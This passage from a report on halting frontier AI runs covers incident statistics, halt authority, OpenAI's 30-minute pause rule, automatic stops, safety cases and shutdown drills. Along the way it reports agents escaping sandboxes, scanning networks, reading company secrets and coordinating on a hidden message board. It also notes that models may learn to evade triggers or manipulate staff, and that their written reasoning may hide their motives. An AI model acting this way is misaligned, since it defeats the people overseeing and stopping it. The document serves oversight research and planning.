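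AI companies have no single measure of danger comparable to a share index. They can set automatic limits on things they can count, such as connections to unknown addresses, but a capable model might learn to stay below them. Restarting after a fixed time is also riskier with AI. Traders can use a 15-minute halt to reconsider their orders, but a model restarted with the same weights, task and tools is likely to behave as it did before. An AI circuit breaker could stop a run automatically, but people should have to approve the restart.

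### What ended past AI incidents

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, to study how often people stop harmful AI systems. The May 2026 edition held 1,480 incidents. He used 80 to develop his questions and gave the other 1,400 to two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Each model independently classified every incident by whether AI was central to the harm, what had stopped the system and whether a stop would have been possible. Perez dropped 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental, leaving 1,213.

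In 972 of these, or about 80 per cent, he found no stop. A later apology, software fix or lawsuit counted as a stop only if it interrupted the system. The table shows what ended the other 241.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---:|---:|
| Decision by a company or other private body | 76 | 32% |
| Order from a government agency or executive | 58 | 24% |
| Court order | 41 | 17% |
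| Cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| Automatic technical cut-off | 32 | 13% |

Institutions made 87 per cent of the stops. In 2021, for example, California's motor-vehicle department suspended the driverless-testing permit of Pony.ai, a self-driving car company. In 2022, a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro. Automatic cut-offs, the closest to what people mean by a kill switch, were the least common kind of stop.

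Perez concluded that in 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone could have stopped the system but did not, as at Davis station. In the other 632, he judged that a stop would have been possible if not for a legal or technical gap. He classed 506 of these as legal gaps, where a way to stop the system existed but nobody had the authority to require its use, and 126 as technical gaps, where someone would have had to build a way to stop it. His example of a legal gap is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate how likely defendants were to reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial bias, but no institution had the job of reviewing or suspending it.

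The balance changes with the kind of harm and the autonomy of the system.

| Incidents with something missing | Legal gap | Technical gap | Legal share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Non-agentic system | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| System assisting a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
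| Agentic system | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The first four rows and the last three are two breakdowns of the same 632 incidents. Perez did not plan this comparison when he registered the study, so it is a lead for further research rather than a tested prediction. Still, it is evidence against a purely legal remedy, because giving an official the power to stop a robot achieves little if the robot cannot detect a hazard or receive the order in time.

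He also found a stop in 32 per cent of incidents with agentic systems, compared with 18 per cent for non-agentic ones. One possible reason is that many of the agentic systems were vehicles, which often need a permit that a regulator can suspend. Software-only AI agents usually have no such permit.

### How much weight the study can bear

The 80 per cent figure describes the database, and the failure rate of AI systems in general may be very different. The database depends on public reports, and although it accepts near misses, a successful stop is less likely to make the news. If a company quietly stops nine problems and misses a tenth, outsiders may hear only about the tenth. The coders also saw at most eight reports per incident, up to about 25,000 characters, so they may have missed stops that appeared in other coverage.

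Some of Perez's classifications are hard to reconcile. He writes that a withdrawal after a completed harm is not a stop, so he found no stop when a shopping centre withdrew its security robots within days of one hitting a child. Yet he counted Uber's suspension of self-driving tests as a stop, although it came after one of the company's cars killed a pedestrian. A stricter reading of his rule would lower the number of stops, and a looser one would raise it.

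The two models gave the same answer in 91 per cent of incidents on whether AI was central, 80 per cent on what stopped the system and 60 per cent on whether a stop was possible. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because most incidents involved no stop. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. The scores were 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 respectively. The figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 63 per cent agreement on what stopped the system, compared with the 80 per cent observed. However, the models' judgements about stops that never happened are weak evidence.

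Perez fixed the coding questions before the models began coding the 1,400 incidents. He registered the rules for settling disagreements only after both models had finished and he had reviewed a preview of 200 incidents. That gave him some room to choose rules that favoured his argument, though he settled ties against it where no other rule applied. Settling the disputed cases the other way would raise the no-stop share to about 86 per cent. Among the 677 incidents on which the models fully agreed, the share was 82.6 per cent, so the main result does not depend on how he broke the ties.

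The models can agree and still be wrong. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which they had agreed and changed the coding of five. He deliberately chose difficult cases, so the error rate across the whole database may be lower. A team of human coders with no stake in his theory would provide a better test.

The finding about missing legal authority is the least secure. Perez instructed the models to class harms from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps because he reasoned that victims mainly lacked a law requiring removal. But a platform also needs a way to recognise the content before it spreads, and Perez acknowledged in his instructions that reliable screening was not technically feasible. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. Reclassifying those cases as technical would cut the legal share from 80 to 41 per cent. Perez tested a smaller change,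 affecting only 78 cases in which the rule settled a disagreement, which cut the legal share to 68 per cent.

The distinction between an unused stop and a missing one is also uncertain. If a company could switch off its system but no law required it to, a coder could record either that the company chose not to use an available stop or that nobody had the authority to make it stop. The models' codes differed on this question in 273 of the 972 incidents. The distinction matters for institutional readiness because the remedy for an unused stop is better decisions inside the company, while the remedy for a missing one is to give someone outside the company the power to force a stop.

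Few of the incidents resemble a halt at a frontier laboratory. Only 120 of the 1,213 involved agentic systems, and 81 of those caused physical harm. Perez found two cases of a system resisting a stop. A Cruise robotaxi drove away from a police officer in 2022, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers after its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither case closely resembles an agent planning to prevent its own shutdown. Of the 30 agentic incidents with a technical gap, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and six involved software agents. The data end in May 2026, before the withdrawal of Fable 5 and the attack on Hugging Face.

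## Who decides to stop, and on what evidence?

Perez's figures suggest that many available stops go unused because nobody decides to use them. A developer can make that less likely by settling before an emergency who may order an immediate halt, who carries it out, who can extend it and who can end it. One person could hold all four powers, but there are good reasons to divide them. An hour's halt causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, so a developer can let many people order one. Restarting a dangerous run may do harm that can't be undone, so fewer people should be able to approve a restart, and they should need more evidence.

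### Dividing the authority

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes such a division for an AI project run by the US government. The project would first define "tripwire capabilities", abilities so dangerous that staff must halt development or deployment until they have effective protections. One candidate is the ability to guide an amateur through every step of designing and deploying a biological weapon. Staff would have to report worrying abilities well before a model reached a tripwire, to give the project's leaders some warning.

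No list of tripwires will cover everything, so any member of the technical staff, however junior, could also halt a training run if they suspected an extreme and imminent risk. They would tell a single point of contact, who would carry out the halt without needing anyone else's agreement. Senior staff would take turns in this role and would not interact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people.

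To extend the halt, the employee might have to send a written justification to the project's compliance and risk-monitoring teams within an hour. If the threat seemed credible, the matter would go to the project's board and a senior government official within several more hours. If nobody had resolved it by then, the board would decide whether to extend the halt or end it. The President could also order a halt, but only through the same contact, because the data centre would have no outside connection to carry a remote command.

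One precedent is Toyota's andon cord, which any worker can pull to stop the production line. An employee could abuse this power to sabotage the project. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a weaker version in which staff may only request a pause and the compliance or risk-monitoring team must answer quickly, but she notes that this may be too slow if a model can get out of control within hours or minutes. Requiring senior approval to continue a halt past the first hour limits the damage a saboteur can do. Each malicious halt would then waste about $306,000, based on the earlier figures for a run on 100,000 accelerators.

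Having a single contact makes a halt quick to order, but at night only if that person is awake and reachable. The contact needs a deputy, and there should be a rule for what happens if neither answers. OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams together, so someone is more likely to see the alert. But each team may then assume that another is dealing with it, as some of the people who walked past Steven McCluskey may have done. One named person on each shift should be responsible for the decision, whoever else is paged.

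All of these arrangements let the organisation that wants the run to continue decide whether to stop it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing independent supervisors inside each laboratory. They would have the same access as an employee but be paid from a fund to which all the laboratories contribute. The supervisors could stop a company from starting a training run above a stated size, releasing a model above a stated level of ability, or letting agents work outside a sandbox (an isolated test environment). A concern would go to a named senior person, then to the company's board, then to an independent outside body, with a time limit at each step. The supervisors could also order a short emergency stop. The company could quickly appeal against it, and only the outside body could extend it.

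Rosenbacke and colleagues take their two-key idea from nuclear weapons, where two officers must turn keys placed too far apart for one person to reach both. Under their proposal, two people would have to agree before starting a system that acts faster than people can respond. Requiring two keys for a halt would be a mistake, because the system would keep running whenever the second person was asleep. Their model for stopping is the poll before a rocket launch, in which a single "no-go" holds the rocket.

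Both proposals make a short halt easy to start but harder to extend, and they give different bodies the power to extend it. Hastings-Woodhouse's board would have authority from Congress over a single project, so it could apply one standard without worrying about a less careful rival. The supervisors in *Who Can Say No?* would depend on a contract with each company, and a company facing an expensive stop could withdraw. *Who Can Say No?* acknowledges this and expects that the arrangement will eventually need a law.

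An outside supervisor may also never use a power it has. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years but did not use its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose recording and reviewing a supervisor's decisions not to act. As of October 2026, they knew of no laboratory that had said who outside the company could stop a training run or deployment.

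### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In August 2026, a month after tracing the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, OpenAI published its rule for pausing suspicious activity. OpenAI says classifiers first inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity.

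If the monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have another 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Up to an hour may therefore pass between the first detection and the pause, on top of any delay before that detection. The monitoring is mandatory for all RL training and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it covers every use with tools.

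The rule puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants the run to continue. They have to show that nothing is wrong, so uncertainty leads to a halt. Without the rule, a responder who wants to stop a run has to persuade colleagues that something is wrong. On 19 July, the rule would have required a pause by 12:33 UTC, five hours before OpenAI's responders began stopping the test runs and more than two hours before the agents read the company's stored secrets. The rule also protects the person who stops the run, because even a junior engineer who pauses an expensive job has followed an instruction and does not have to defend a hunch.

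It is less clear whether the rule would have led to a pause on 27 June, when responders saw agents scanning OpenAI's network and advised against stopping them. The scan was real, so on a strict reading the alert was not false and the responders would have had to pause the agents. But if they thought scanning was normal for a hacking test, they might have classed the alert as false and let the agents continue. OpenAI could close this gap by counting an alert as false only if the activity did not happen or someone had authorised it beforehand.

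A team may be tempted to dismiss an alert as false to avoid losing a day's work. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose recording every override of a stop with a name and a reason, and a company could do the same for every alert it dismisses. Someone with no stake in the run could then check a sample of the dismissals.

A model's written reasoning may be misleading evidence. OpenAI's automated investigators read it where they can, but Forlini points out that research, including work by Anthropic, has found that it does not always reflect a model's real motives or goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions in their reasoning. Records of what the model did with its tools are a useful check because they do not depend on the model's account of its actions.

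The monitoring overhead of about 20 per cent applies only to the inference being monitored, meaning the computing used to run a model and produce its output. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) overstates this by describing it as dedicating a fifth of a computing cluster to the task. If a training run uses half its computing to generate attempts, monitoring them adds only about 10 per cent to the whole run. For the 100,000 accelerators in the earlier example, that would be $20,000 an hour, or $480,000 a day. The monitoring would pay for itself if it prevented one $100 million loss every seven months.

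### How likely does an emergency have to be?

Responders rarely know whether an alert is real, so they need to know how likely an emergency must be for a pause to be worthwhile. Let p be the probability that the emergency is real, C the loss from a needless pause, and L the loss that a timely pause prevents in a real emergency, minus the loss the pause itself causes.

Pausing therefore has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, because the money is wasted only if the alert is false. Continuing has an expected cost of p × L. Pausing is the cheaper choice when

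p × L > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L).

Suppose C is $200,000, the cost of one idle hour in the earlier example, and L is $100 million. The threshold is then 200,000 / 100,200,000, or about 0.2 per cent. A responder who is 99 per cent sure that the alert is false should still pause for an hour. The fuller figure of $306,000 for C raises the threshold only to 0.3 per cent.

Nobody can reliably tell a 0.1 per cent chance from a 0.5 per cent chance in half an hour at night. This is a good argument for OpenAI's rule, "Pause unless you can show that the alert is false", which leads to roughly the same decisions as a threshold of 0.2 per cent without requiring anyone to estimate a probability.

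The threshold depends heavily on the inputs, as these invented cases show.

| Situation | C | L | Pause if p exceeds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One-hour pause | $200,000 | $100 million | 0.2% |
| Each false alarm also makes responders less alert | $300,000 | $100 million | 0.3% |
| The company counts only a tenth of the loss | $200,000 | $10 million | 2.0% |
| It also values an hour's delay at $1 million | $1 million | $10 million | 9.1% |
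| The planner considers only a typical, small emergency | $200,000 | $1 million | 16.7% |
| Two-week pause | $67.2 million | $100 million | 40.2% |

Alert fatigue, the tendency to take alarms less seriously after many false ones, barely changes the threshold. The second row assumes that each false alarm makes responders 0.1 percentage points less likely to act on the next real emergency. With $100 million at stake, this adds $100,000 to the cost of a needless pause.

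The greater danger is that fatigue distorts the responders' judgement of p. If one alert in 500 is real, a responder who dismisses all of them unread will be right 99.8 per cent of the time. After months of this, people come to assume that the next alert is false too, much as the operators at La Porte blamed a familiar fault for their high-pressure alarms. A company should therefore judge its responders by the real problems they miss, and use planted alerts to measure this if real ones are rare. It can also make false alarms less disruptive by pausing only the agents that caused the alert. OpenAI's August post gives no false-alarm rate, so outsiders cannot tell how much fatigue to expect.

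Commercial pressure has a much larger effect. A company bears the whole cost of a pause, but other people may bear most of the loss if it doesn't pause, as Hugging Face did in July. If the company counts only a tenth of the loss, its threshold rises from 0.2 to 2 per cent. If it also fears falling behind a rival and puts the cost of delay at $1 million an hour, the threshold reaches 9 per cent, even if nobody in the company is reckless. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) questions whether laboratories will slow down against their financial interests, and notes that in February Anthropic softened an earlier commitment to pause. Setting the trigger in advance helps, as does giving the decision to someone who is not responsible for the run's schedule.

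The size of the loss is also uncertain, and planners who use a typical value can badly misjudge when to stop. Suppose nine emergencies in ten would cost $1 million and the tenth would cost $1 billion. The average loss is about $101 million, which puts the threshold for stopping at a 0.2 per cent probability of an emergency. A planner who considered only the $1 million emergencies would wait until the probability was almost 17 per cent, ignoring nearly all the expected loss.

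The formula can't help a responder distinguish between alerts if the possible losses include mass deaths or a permanent loss of control. As L grows without limit, the threshold approaches zero, and a responder following the formula would pause on every alert, however implausible. The company then has to decide before the run begins whether to accept the risk at all, which is the purpose of tripwires.

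Longer pauses need stronger evidence. Two idle weeks cost $67.2 million in the earlier example, so committing to them at the outset would require a 40 per cent chance of a real emergency. In practice, staff can instead pause briefly, investigate, and extend the pause if the danger starts to look more likely. This supports Hastings-Woodhouse's requirement for increasingly senior approval. It also means that staff have to learn or fix something during the pause, because otherwise they only postpone the danger.

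### Automatic stops

OpenAI can now carry out a stop far faster than its staff can decide on one. In November, OpenAI described a system called Control Room, which stops models in research workloads from producing output within 35 seconds of an order. It is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so individual research projects do not need their own shutdown mechanism. The staff who respond to incidents may still take 30 minutes to decide whether to order a stop. OpenAI can save little more time unless it lets software make some of these decisions.

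OpenAI says it is working towards graded responses to misbehaviour by its models, ending in fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). For now, people decide in most cases, but some stops are automatic. Work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The training guidelines that OpenAI published in September also include an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

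That second mechanism only partly solves the problem of a sleeping contact, because someone can acknowledge an alert from bed and go back to sleep. The company still needs the 30-minute limit, and it would be safer if software also enforced that limit by pausing the run unless a responder had entered a reason to continue.

Internet access is a good trigger for automatically stopping a training run because OpenAI no longer gives frontier models live internet access during training. Any connection breaks that rule, and few have an innocent explanation. Network scanning during a hacking test was a much worse trigger because the test could explain it. Developers can therefore make automatic stops more reliable by giving models fewer permissions, so that more kinds of misbehaviour are unmistakable.

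The threshold formula helps to decide which stops to automate. Suppose 5 per cent of a detector's warnings are real, and a real emergency would cost $100 million. An automatic one-hour pause in training is worthwhile, since 5 per cent is far above the 0.2 per cent threshold. Withdrawing a widely used model, at a cost of $50 million, would have a threshold of 33 per cent, so a person should check the warning first, or the software should do something cheaper, such as suspending the affected accounts.

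People are better than software at noticing dangers that nobody thought to program into a detector, and at weighing effects on others, such as a hospital that relies on the model. An automatic trigger isn't affected by fatigue or by reluctance to annoy colleagues. But a model might learn to avoid the trigger, and an attacker could set it off repeatedly to disrupt a company's work. A developer can cover some of each method's weaknesses by letting either a person or the software start a halt independently.

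### What must a company show before it restarts?

In many dangerous industries, operators support important safety decisions with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposed applying the idea to training. It calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier RL run, ideally meeting the standard of a full safety case.

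The documentation would cover how training discourages misbehaviour, how the company contains the model, and how it monitors the run, and would need evidence for each. To show that a model cannot reach the internet, for example, a company might have other capable models try to escape from the same environment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes such tests, in which teams of its strongest models try to get online or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. However, a model in training may become more capable than the models that tested its sandbox. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines partly address this by recommending tests with checkpoints from frontier runs.

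The financial journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how OpenAI would review the safety case for a training run. Someone other than the case's author looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. The senior leader in charge of the run is directly responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and the company takes this into account when assessing that leader's performance.

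Before OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations in July, someone filing a dissent report might have asked what would stop the agents from finding another way onto the internet, and OpenAI could have tested this by letting similar agents try. But the dissenter would have needed to know about the agents' message board.

The guidelines also require a plan for pausing every affected run if a new discovery, such as a security flaw, undermines the safety case. This is valuable because the failure of an assumption in the case then triggers a pause. If the case for one run depends on a particular sandbox and someone escapes from it, every other run that relies on that sandbox has to pause too.

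Because each reviewer has a veto, a restart needs unanimous approval from the senior leaders. That is a demanding standard, but they all work for the company, and at least two of them are responsible for its research. The company's internal oversight bodies, such as the Safety and Security Committee, can see the case. *Managing frontier AI risk* says only that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's decisions in general, and that the board's committee may oversee them. Hastings-Woodhouse would instead require more than a simple majority of the project's board to approve a restart. Rosenbacke and colleagues would look for evidence that such reviews have an effect, such as the number of decisions that changed after someone challenged them.

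The September guidelines apply only to RL training. By November, OpenAI also required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. OpenAI described the guidelines as early. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that anyone can yet make a safety case for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. US nuclear regulators expect a reactor's designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less often than once in 10,000 years. There is no established way to calculate a comparable figure for an AI training run.

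Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that long pauses are likely if a developer must make a convincing safety case before it continues, because nobody can yet make one for very advanced models. A company could avoid these pauses by accepting a weaker case, and competition gives it a reason to. OpenAI's halt after the incident of 20 September lasted 11 days. In December, the company said that pausing its most capable models had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other laboratories had comparable standards.

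Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in August that labs should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than delay for a fixed period. Axios added that market pressure would help determine how long they took. A company will find it easier to follow Toner's approach if it writes its restart conditions before a halt, when nobody knows whose project those conditions will delay.

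## How can readiness be tested before an emergency?

To find out whether staff can carry out a plan for halting a run, someone has to make them try. An outsider who reads the plan learns only what the company intended when it wrote it. A company can write down who may stop a run, what evidence triggers a halt and what it must show before work resumes, and still fail to stop in time. The plan may name a contact who has since left, or depend on a dashboard that goes down in the same emergency. OpenAI already had a published framework for dangerous models when its responders let the agents continue on 27 June.

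*Drill muscle memory*, an anonymous engineering guide from sysdesign-wiki, points out that automated tests can confirm that an emergency procedure works, but not that staff know it exists, can find the instructions when their usual screens are down, or know who decides when a colleague in another time zone is unavailable.

### What an outsider could measure

The time to halt is the sum of three intervals:

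time to halt = time to detect + time to decide + time to carry out

A company should report the time taken for detection, decision and shutdown separately, because delays at each stage have different remedies. Detection ends when an alert reaches a person, decision ends when someone with authority gives the order, and shutdown ends when the last copy stops at the last site. On 19 July, OpenAI took more than five hours after the alert to begin stopping the runs, and better shutdown software would not have shortened that wait.

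The table adds four other measures and shows how a company could flatter each result, deliberately or not.

| Measure | How to test it | How the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | Plant a harmless imitation of misbehaviour and time the alert | Staff know what the tester will plant |
| Time to decide | Time the interval from alert to order | Staff are expecting a test |
| Time to carry out | Time the interval from the order to the last activity | The clock stops when the command goes out |
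| Copies and sites reached | Compare the copies that stopped with an independent count | The company counts only the copies on its own list |
| Activity left running | Plant harmless scripts, scheduled tasks and rented machines, then count the survivors | The tester plants only obvious ones |
| Evidence preserved | Ask investigators to reconstruct the hour before the halt | Staff save extra records before an announced test |
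| Time to a safe restart | Time the interval from the halt until the company meets its restart conditions | The company restarts without fixing the cause |

The count of copies is easy to get wrong. If OpenAI's list omitted the checkpoint that the company found still running on 29 July, a score based on that list could have been 100 per cent. An outsider could check the list against cloud bills, scheduler records and network traffic. The company should also report the number of copies it missed, because a halt that reaches 998 of 1,000 agents achieves little if one of the other two has an administrator's password.

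A quick restart can also be a bad sign, as it was when OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations in July. A company should therefore report how long the restart took and whether the same fault returned.

One successful test is weak evidence that a team is ready. Suppose a company wants 95 per cent confidence that its staff respond in time to at least 95 per cent of alerts. It would need 59 successful tests in a row, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. That would take almost 15 years at one test a quarter, or little more than a year at one a week, and the result holds only if the team and its tools stay the same throughout. Tests that are easy to repeat can therefore show how reliable a team is, while those that are hard to repeat are mainly useful for finding faults.

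### From the meeting room to live traffic

The cheapest test is a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an invented emergency while a facilitator reveals the facts in stages. It works well for testing authority and communication. For example, a facilitator could recreate the events of 27 June by giving the on-call staff an alert about network scanning and telling only another team about the agents' message board. The exercise would show whether that information reached the person deciding whether to stop, but not whether anyone's commands worked.

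In an unannounced call-out, a tester sends a planted alert at, say, 3 a.m. on a Sunday and times how long staff take to order a halt. The tester can make the test harder by declaring the first contact unreachable. Staff must treat the alert as real until someone tells them otherwise, and one person who knows about the test should be ready to end it if a real emergency begins. If call-outs are frequent, staff may start to assume that every alert is a drill. The company can reduce that risk by counting it as a failure when staff dismiss an alert without investigating, even if the alert was planted.

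A live stop also tests the machinery. A developer could choose a small reinforcement learning run whose delay would harm nobody, let the model work with real tools in a closed environment, and order a halt without warning the team. Responders would carry out the full shutdown sequence and search for anything the tester had left running. On the earlier assumptions, stopping a run on 1,000 accelerators for an hour and then taking 1,000 seconds to restart it would cost about $2,600. A small run can't show how a 2-gigawatt campus would behave, so the developer would have to repeat the test at larger scales, after agreeing on the power reduction with the grid operator.

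The most disruptive test is to move real users to a fallback. A developer might send 1 per cent of requests to the previous model for an hour, then all requests from one region. This would show whether the older model had enough servers and which customers' software broke. Customers should agree to such tests in their contracts, and the developer should leave out any hospital or utility that has not yet shown it can cope with the switch.

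According to the engineering guide, a drill should never affect customers, and a company whose drill risks an outage is practising the wrong thing. This is sound advice for practising emergency logins but not for finding dependencies, since a customer may not know that its software needs a particular model until that model is unavailable. It is better to discover this during a short interruption at a quiet hour, with engineers ready to reverse it, than during a real withdrawal.

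Developers can also replay an old incident. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI ran the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack through its new monitoring. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox. Replays are easy to run and repeat, but OpenAI built the monitoring after studying this attack, so the test was easier than a new incident would be. Recorded agents also cannot change their behaviour in response to new safeguards.

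Detection may get harder as models change. OpenAI says it tests each model's "monitorability", meaning how reliably a monitor can spot mistakes or unsafe behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. If a new model's written reasoning reveals less, the detection time measured on the previous model may no longer hold, so the company would have to repeat its planted tests for each new model.

### Cloudflare's drill

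Large technology companies already hold exercises of this kind. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for other companies' websites, had global outages on 18 November and 5 December 2025, and its *Code Orange* describes the repairs that followed. Cloudflare controls its engineers' access with its own security products, so an outage could lock them out of the tools they needed to fix it. Only a handful of people could use the emergency access route, and it covered few tools.

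Cloudflare created backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services and tested them in small teams. On 7 April 2026, it held a drill with more than 200 people across its engineering department. A separate communications team practised turning engineers' findings into updates for customers. The company now sends these updates at fixed intervals, such as every 30 or 60 minutes, even when it has nothing new to report.

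An AI laboratory could lock itself out in a similar way if its engineers rely on the halted model to read logs, write fixes or monitor other models. Hugging Face had a related problem in July, when the filters on commercial models blocked its investigation. A halt drill should therefore require staff to do these tasks without the halted model.

The comparison has limits, because Cloudflare mainly practises keeping a service running. If its bot detector cannot read either a new configuration or the old one, the system lets customers' traffic through unchecked. An AI developer would usually want a training run to stop if its monitor fails, and can test this by switching the monitor off.

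Cloudflare gives the date and attendance of its drill but no timings or list of what went wrong. Its account shows that a company can take 200 engineers off other work to practise, but not how well they did. The engineering guide says that in the December outage, a kill-switch path that had gone unused for seven years failed the first time anyone tried it. Cloudflare's own post mentions only a control flag and code that looked up a missing object. If the guide is right, one drill might have found the fault.

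### How much downtime can a laboratory afford?

Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, argues for AI shutdown drills in *One “9” of uptime reliability for dangerously powerful AIs might suffice*. AI companies try to keep their public services available more than 99.9 per cent of the time. If they held dangerously powerful models to the same standard, they could tolerate very few false alarms, which would make those models harder to control. Greenblatt thinks companies can relax this standard for the most important and dangerous uses, such as internal research.

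His example is an AI that is unavailable on one randomly chosen day each week. Research would slow by about a seventh, probably less, because people could do other work that day. By the same reasoning, 10 per cent downtime should reduce productivity by little more than 10 per cent, which he considers a tolerable loss for the sake of safety. A laboratory could then halt its models for a few hours or a day to investigate an alarm, shut down some uses in conditions it had not planned for, and run drills.

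The drills would test whether the shutdown process works and reveal uses that nobody knew were critical. Greenblatt compares them to scheduled brownouts, in which engineers briefly switch off a service to find out what depends on it.

A 99.9 per cent uptime standard allows less than nine hours of downtime a year, or about 44 minutes a month, so a monthly one-hour drill would break it by itself. A standard that allows 10 per cent downtime permits 876 hours a year, or 36.5 days. OpenAI's 11-day halt after the September incident would have used less than a third of that.

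Monthly drills are much easier to justify than 10 per cent downtime. For the run on 100,000 accelerators in the earlier example, using the whole 10 per cent allowance would mean 876 idle hours and cost about $175 million a year. To break even, it would have to prevent almost two $100 million losses a year. A planned one-hour stop each month would cost about $3.1 million a year, including restarts, and would break even if it prevented one such loss every 32 years.

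Losing a tenth of its research time would put a company five weeks behind after a year. In a close race, that is a serious objection to frequent long halts, but a monthly drill takes 12 hours plus some time to restart. Greenblatt's argument applies only to work that can wait. One reader replied to him that everyday AI tools may need at least 99.99 per cent uptime, because a short failure can block a lot of other work. Models that monitor other models are in the same category, so a laboratory needs a substitute for them before it starts the drill.

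### What company frameworks promise

Few companies have publicly promised tests like these. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frontier safety policies of 12 companies as of December 2025. Nine had conditions for halting deployment plans, and eight had them for development plans. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had both, while Cohere had neither.

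METR counts a policy if it commits the company to stop when a dangerous ability appears before the right protections are ready. A company can usually keep that commitment by postponing its next step, which doesn't require a night shift, a list of running copies of the model or a way to revoke an agent's credentials.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 company frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. Many companies said only that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, and often did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto.

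For escalating incidents, Anthropic scored 25 per cent because it had promised procedures without describing them. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a framework may not reflect what a company does, and that they scored whether commitments were present, not their quality. A company could therefore score well with a detailed plan that nobody had tried, or badly despite having a well-practised private procedure.

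Anthropic has since removed the promise that Stelling and colleagues marked down. The table compares version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in May 2025, with version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

| Subject | May 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Pause if a model in training matches one that needs stronger security than the company has | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
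| A deployed model without adequate safeguards | Replace it with a less capable model if interim measures fail | No equivalent rule |
| Incident procedures | Develop them for training pauses, threats to model weights and severe jailbreaks | No equivalent commitment |
| Exercises | Run them to ensure readiness for those incidents | No equivalent commitment |
| Records | Keep logs where needed for monitoring | Keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development once AI can automate research |

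The pause commitment attracted most of the attention. In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing the scaling of its models, or delaying new ones, whenever it could not follow its own safety procedures. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive making a similar argument, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

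The old pledge was weaker than it sounded. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy. Anthropic had also said it might relax key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

The new commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case for their safety and it cannot yet match them. Neither commitment covers a close race in which one rival's safeguards are weak or unknown, when the pressure to continue would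 be greatest. In that case, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing".

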